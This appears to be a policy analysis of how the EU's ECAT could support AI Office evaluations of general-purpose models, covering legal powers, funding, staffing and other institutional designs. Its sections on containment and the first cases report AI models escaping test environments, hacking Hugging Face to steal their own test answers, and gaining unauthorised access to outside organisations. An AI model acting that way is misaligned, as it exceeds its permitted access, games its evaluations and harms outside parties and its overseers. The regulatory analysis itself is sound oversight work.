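The Commission tied ECAT to AI supervision before lawmakers had adopted the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the AI Office inside DG CONNECT. Article 5 required the Office to work with other departments, and notably with ECAT on "the evaluation and testing of general-purpose AI models and systems". A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products.

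The clause commits the Office to very little, and a few meetings a year would arguably satisfy it. Article 3 makes the Office itself responsible for developing methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, and for running evaluations when it investigates a suspected breach. The decision gives ECAT no task, staff or money of its own.

### Joint work so far

The joint work that the Commission has published carries the name of the JRC, ECAT's parent body. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC worked closely with the AI Office to coordinate a pool of outside experts, according to *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). The experts wrote six reports on questions such as how much computing power should bring a model under the act and when a modified model counts as a new one. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers have duties under the act.

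One of the six borrows an idea from platform regulation, where the DSA already classifies platforms by their number of users. Developers would report each month how many people use their models, and the AI Office would add up the figures to decide whether a model's reach alone made it a systemic risk, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale harm arising from the most capable models.

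In February 2026, AI Office and JRC staff also published a paper in *Science* with outside researchers. According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), it discusses how evaluations can give useful information about risks without overburdening developers. ECAT's staff may well have contributed to some of this work, since the JRC's AI researchers are also based in Seville. But classifying models and debating how much testing is enough are different from testing a model for a case.

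ECAT may also take part in the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the act. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists ECAT as represented on the board. But *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, lists one representative per member state, with the AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor as observers. If ECAT attends, it is probably as an adviser.

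### Who wants to build on ECAT

Two proposals from 2026 would give ECAT a larger role, but both would move it into a new agency rather than create a second such unit for AI. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (Mariniello, 2026), a brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, proposes forming an agency for the DSA by splitting off ECAT and DG CONNECT's DSA unit. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes one agency for platforms, data and AI, and suggests ECAT as its "ready-made and inhouse knowledge base".

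Both proposals value ECAT for its specialists. Mariniello calls it an "ideal knowledge base" because the Commission launched it to supply scientific and technical expertise, a reason based on its mission rather than its results. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, argues that the Commission needs its own engineers and data scientists so that it depends less on consultants. That is a good reason to employ them, but it applies equally to employing them inside DG CONNECT.

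### Powers, access and money

The AI Act gives the Commission three powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence. The AI Office first asks for documents. If they are insufficient, or if the act's panel of independent scientists alerts it to a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to act.

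| | DSA, with ECAT's support | AI Act, through the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests, voluntary interviews, inspections of premises | Requests for documents and information (Article 91) |
| Testing | Access to databases and algorithms; outside tests with scripted accounts | Evaluation through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code (Article 92) |
| Remedies | Fines or binding commitments | Orders to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93); fines or binding commitments |
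| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Funding | Yearly fee on very large platforms | EU budget |

According to Christoph, Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent of the DSA's inspections. Inspectors on site can find documents that nobody knew to request. Without inspections, a regulator depends more on informants and on what the developer chooses to hand over. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may partly make up for this.

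Access to the system being tested is a bigger difference. ECAT can study a recommender system from outside because a platform has to show its output to the public, but an AI developer can reserve a model for a few customers or its own staff. In July 2026, days before Article 92 took effect, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to obtain some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Open-weight models, however, are easier to examine than any platform, because anyone can download them and a tester can run a copy on government machines without asking the developer.

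Models are also easier to retest than a social network's recommendations. Those shift from week to week, but a saved version of a model stays the same, so a second team can repeat the test if the developer keeps that version available. The result may still go out of date quickly, because developers often replace their models and users can make an old model more capable by giving it new tools.

The two laws also differ in who pays for supervision. In its 2024 decision, the European Commission staffed the Office by moving officials within DG CONNECT, and paid for other staff and operations from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The AI Act charges developers no supervisory fee. Zenner and Koomen would add such fees where they are missing, since a regulator with its own income is harder to weaken by cutting its budget.

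A fee would help the AI Office less than it might seem. Even while collecting DSA fees, the Commission hired slowly and reported paying ECAT less. The DSA fee's design would also work poorly for charging AI developers because it exempts unprofitable companies. A developer that spent everything it earned on training would pay nothing, however dangerous its models. A charge based on turnover or computing power would avoid that.

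Neither design offers an obvious way to compete with the pay at developers. The AI Office can offer less freedom to publish than ECAT, at least for work on dangerous capabilities, because a detailed paper on how a model helped build a weapon would be dangerous.

Testing models takes computing power too. A simulated-user audit mainly needs accounts and people to label the content those accounts are shown. An evaluator of an open-weight model has to supply the machines to run it, and an AI agent may work for hours on each attempt at a task. The 2024 decision requires the Office to cooperate with EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, but reserves no computing time for the Office.

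### Which testing skills carry over

Much of what ECAT's staff know would be useful in an AI case. They can write a precise information request, notice what a company left out of its risk assessment, and keep evidence in a form that a court will accept. Mariniello gives the example of X's August 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, which did not mention that people might use Grok to make sexual images of minors, as they did a few months later. Spotting such a gap takes much the same skill whether the company runs a social network or trains a model.

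The same statistical problem also arises in evaluations of AI models. Like 500 videos in one account's feed, ten attempts by a model at the same hacking task are not independent pieces of evidence.

Of the risks named in the Commission's guidance, ECAT's experience is most relevant to manipulation. A tester can check whether a chatbot pushes users towards a political view or an unhealthy attachment by comparing its responses to different scripted users, much as in a platform audit. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, so it and ECAT may examine the same product under different laws. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, which suggests that being in the same institution isn't enough to ensure coordination.

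A platform audit usually measures what a typical user gets, while a test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model can do at its best. Even a rare success matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of carrying out a certain break-in on each independent attempt. A tester who makes 40 attempts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing only failures (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), and would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

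The success rate also depends on the tester. Better instructions and tools might raise it from one in 100 to one in five, and the same 40 attempts would then almost certainly reveal the danger. A negative result therefore means little unless the testers were good at drawing out what the model can do. Testers also need to know enough biology or computer security to recognise a dangerous answer, which they would not learn from auditing recommender systems.

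Regulators that test AI models also have to contain them. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. They then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their own test, as The Next Web reported. A badly run test of a model can therefore harm outsiders rather than just produce a wrong number, as a badly run audit of TikTok would. An AI regulator that copied ECAT's laboratory would also need security engineers, whom ECAT has had little reason to hire.

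### What the AI Office has built

The AI Office employed more than 125 people in May 2026, according to the European Commission. They work in six units, several of which promote the use of AI or fund research. In July, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, almost exactly ECAT's size a year earlier. But ECAT supports a separate and much larger DSA supervision staff.

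Five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Zenner and Koomen arrive at 140 by allowing ten people for each company, and their figure includes some work on data law. They took that ratio from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, so it reflects experience with banks and may be quite wrong for AI.

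The Office's evaluators work in the same department as the officials who handle its cases. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Office has some freedom in its daily work but no legal autonomy from the Commission. Sharing a department should spare the Office the delays that come with ECAT's distance from Brussels, but it also gives the evaluators less separation from the people who need a case to succeed.

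The AI Office can get outside help from the act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can raise alerts and whom the Office can appoint to carry out evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The panel met in person for the first time only on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office has also invited bids from contractors, and one part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents.

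Outside advisers can have conflicts of interest, a risk that ECAT reduces by employing permanent staff. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those who can have probably worked for the developers or hope to. Zenner and Koomen want outside advisers to disclose their commercial ties and to wait before advising on a former client's case.

### The first cases under the AI Act

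The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them the same month to send developers questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Office asked, among other things, whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

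Two of those companies may soon face formal investigations. The Commission has questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these documents insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

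Before anyone argues about evidence, the cases may depend on whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests inside a company. Some lawyers contend that it does, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models that escaped. If OpenAI was already selling Sol at the time, the case for an exemption looks weaker, because the company would have had a duty to assess the model's risks however it was using it.

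The Commission could probably build much of either case without running a model, because the breaches are over and the best evidence is in the companies' logs, test plans and internal messages. A computer security specialist would be more useful here than an expert in recommender systems.

### Three other designs

A government can share a technical team among several authorities instead of placing it in a research service with one main client. France's PEReN, a team of data scientists and engineers, serves several regulators and ministries. The best argument for sharing a team is that many authorities need such skills but can't each keep a laboratory busy. Marcelin found that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points for the AI Act, so many national authorities are presumably starting with little technical capacity. Zenner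 and Koomen note that TikTok's recommender system must comply with four EU laws at once. A shared team could design one test for several of them.

If ECAT also worked for other regulators, it could share its methods more freely than its data, because the DSA would still limit the reuse of platform data and other laws have their own secrecy rules. If two regulators wanted the same engineers, someone would have to decide whose case came first.

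The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models but can't fine a company or order it to change anything. The best argument for this design is that a developer may show an unreleased model to scientists who might help fix it, but hide it from an official who might use the results in a penalty case. ECAT has no powers either, but it works for an enforcer, so a company has reason to be guarded with it. The weakness of the British design is that a developer can refuse testing or ignore a worrying result. Because a voluntary institute works best while companies want its help, the AI Office needs powers it can use when they won't cooperate.

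An independent agency addresses a different problem, political pressure on the Commission. Mariniello illustrates this with a simple game between the EU and the United States. The EU gains B by enforcing its rules against an American company. If the United States responds with tariffs, the EU loses D, which is larger than B. Tariffs also hurt the United States, so a US government that decides case by case won't impose them, and the EU enforces. But if the United States can commit itself to answering every enforcement with tariffs, the EU gets B − D by enforcing, which is less than zero, so it doesn't enforce and gets zero.

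If an independent agency handled enforcement, the Commission could no longer stop a case to please Washington. Tariffs would then cost the United States money without winning any concessions. This argument assumes that foreign governments could not apply pressure elsewhere, but they could still press lawmakers to amend the act or cut the agency's budget. Mariniello also reports that in other fields, some studies find that independence improves regulation while others find no effect, and that the benefit disappears where governments keep control in practice. He concedes that there is no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced the digital laws incorrectly.

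Mariniello recommends an agency of 200 to 250 people for the DSA, which attracts the most political pressure because it touches on free speech. He finds that a separate agency may be unsuitable for the AI Act for now. The legal obstacle is fairly small, since much of the act resembles product regulation and leaves the enforcer limited discretion, but he objects that the law keeps changing. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments before the act had fully taken effect. He argues that the Commission needs the people who understand the rules while lawmakers are still rewriting them.

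Zenner and Koomen would include AI in the agency they propose, which they plan for the 2028 to 2034 EU budget period, when they expect the law to be more settled. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to assess by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency. National governments may object to the cost. They have also been reluctant to give up their own powers, according to *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

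Under Mariniello's proposal, ECAT would leave the Commission for the DSA agency, much as JRC experts once moved to Finland to set up the European Chemicals Agency, while AI enforcement would stay with the Commission. The AI Office would then have to negotiate with a separate body for the testing help that, under the 2024 decision, it is meant to seek from another Commission department.
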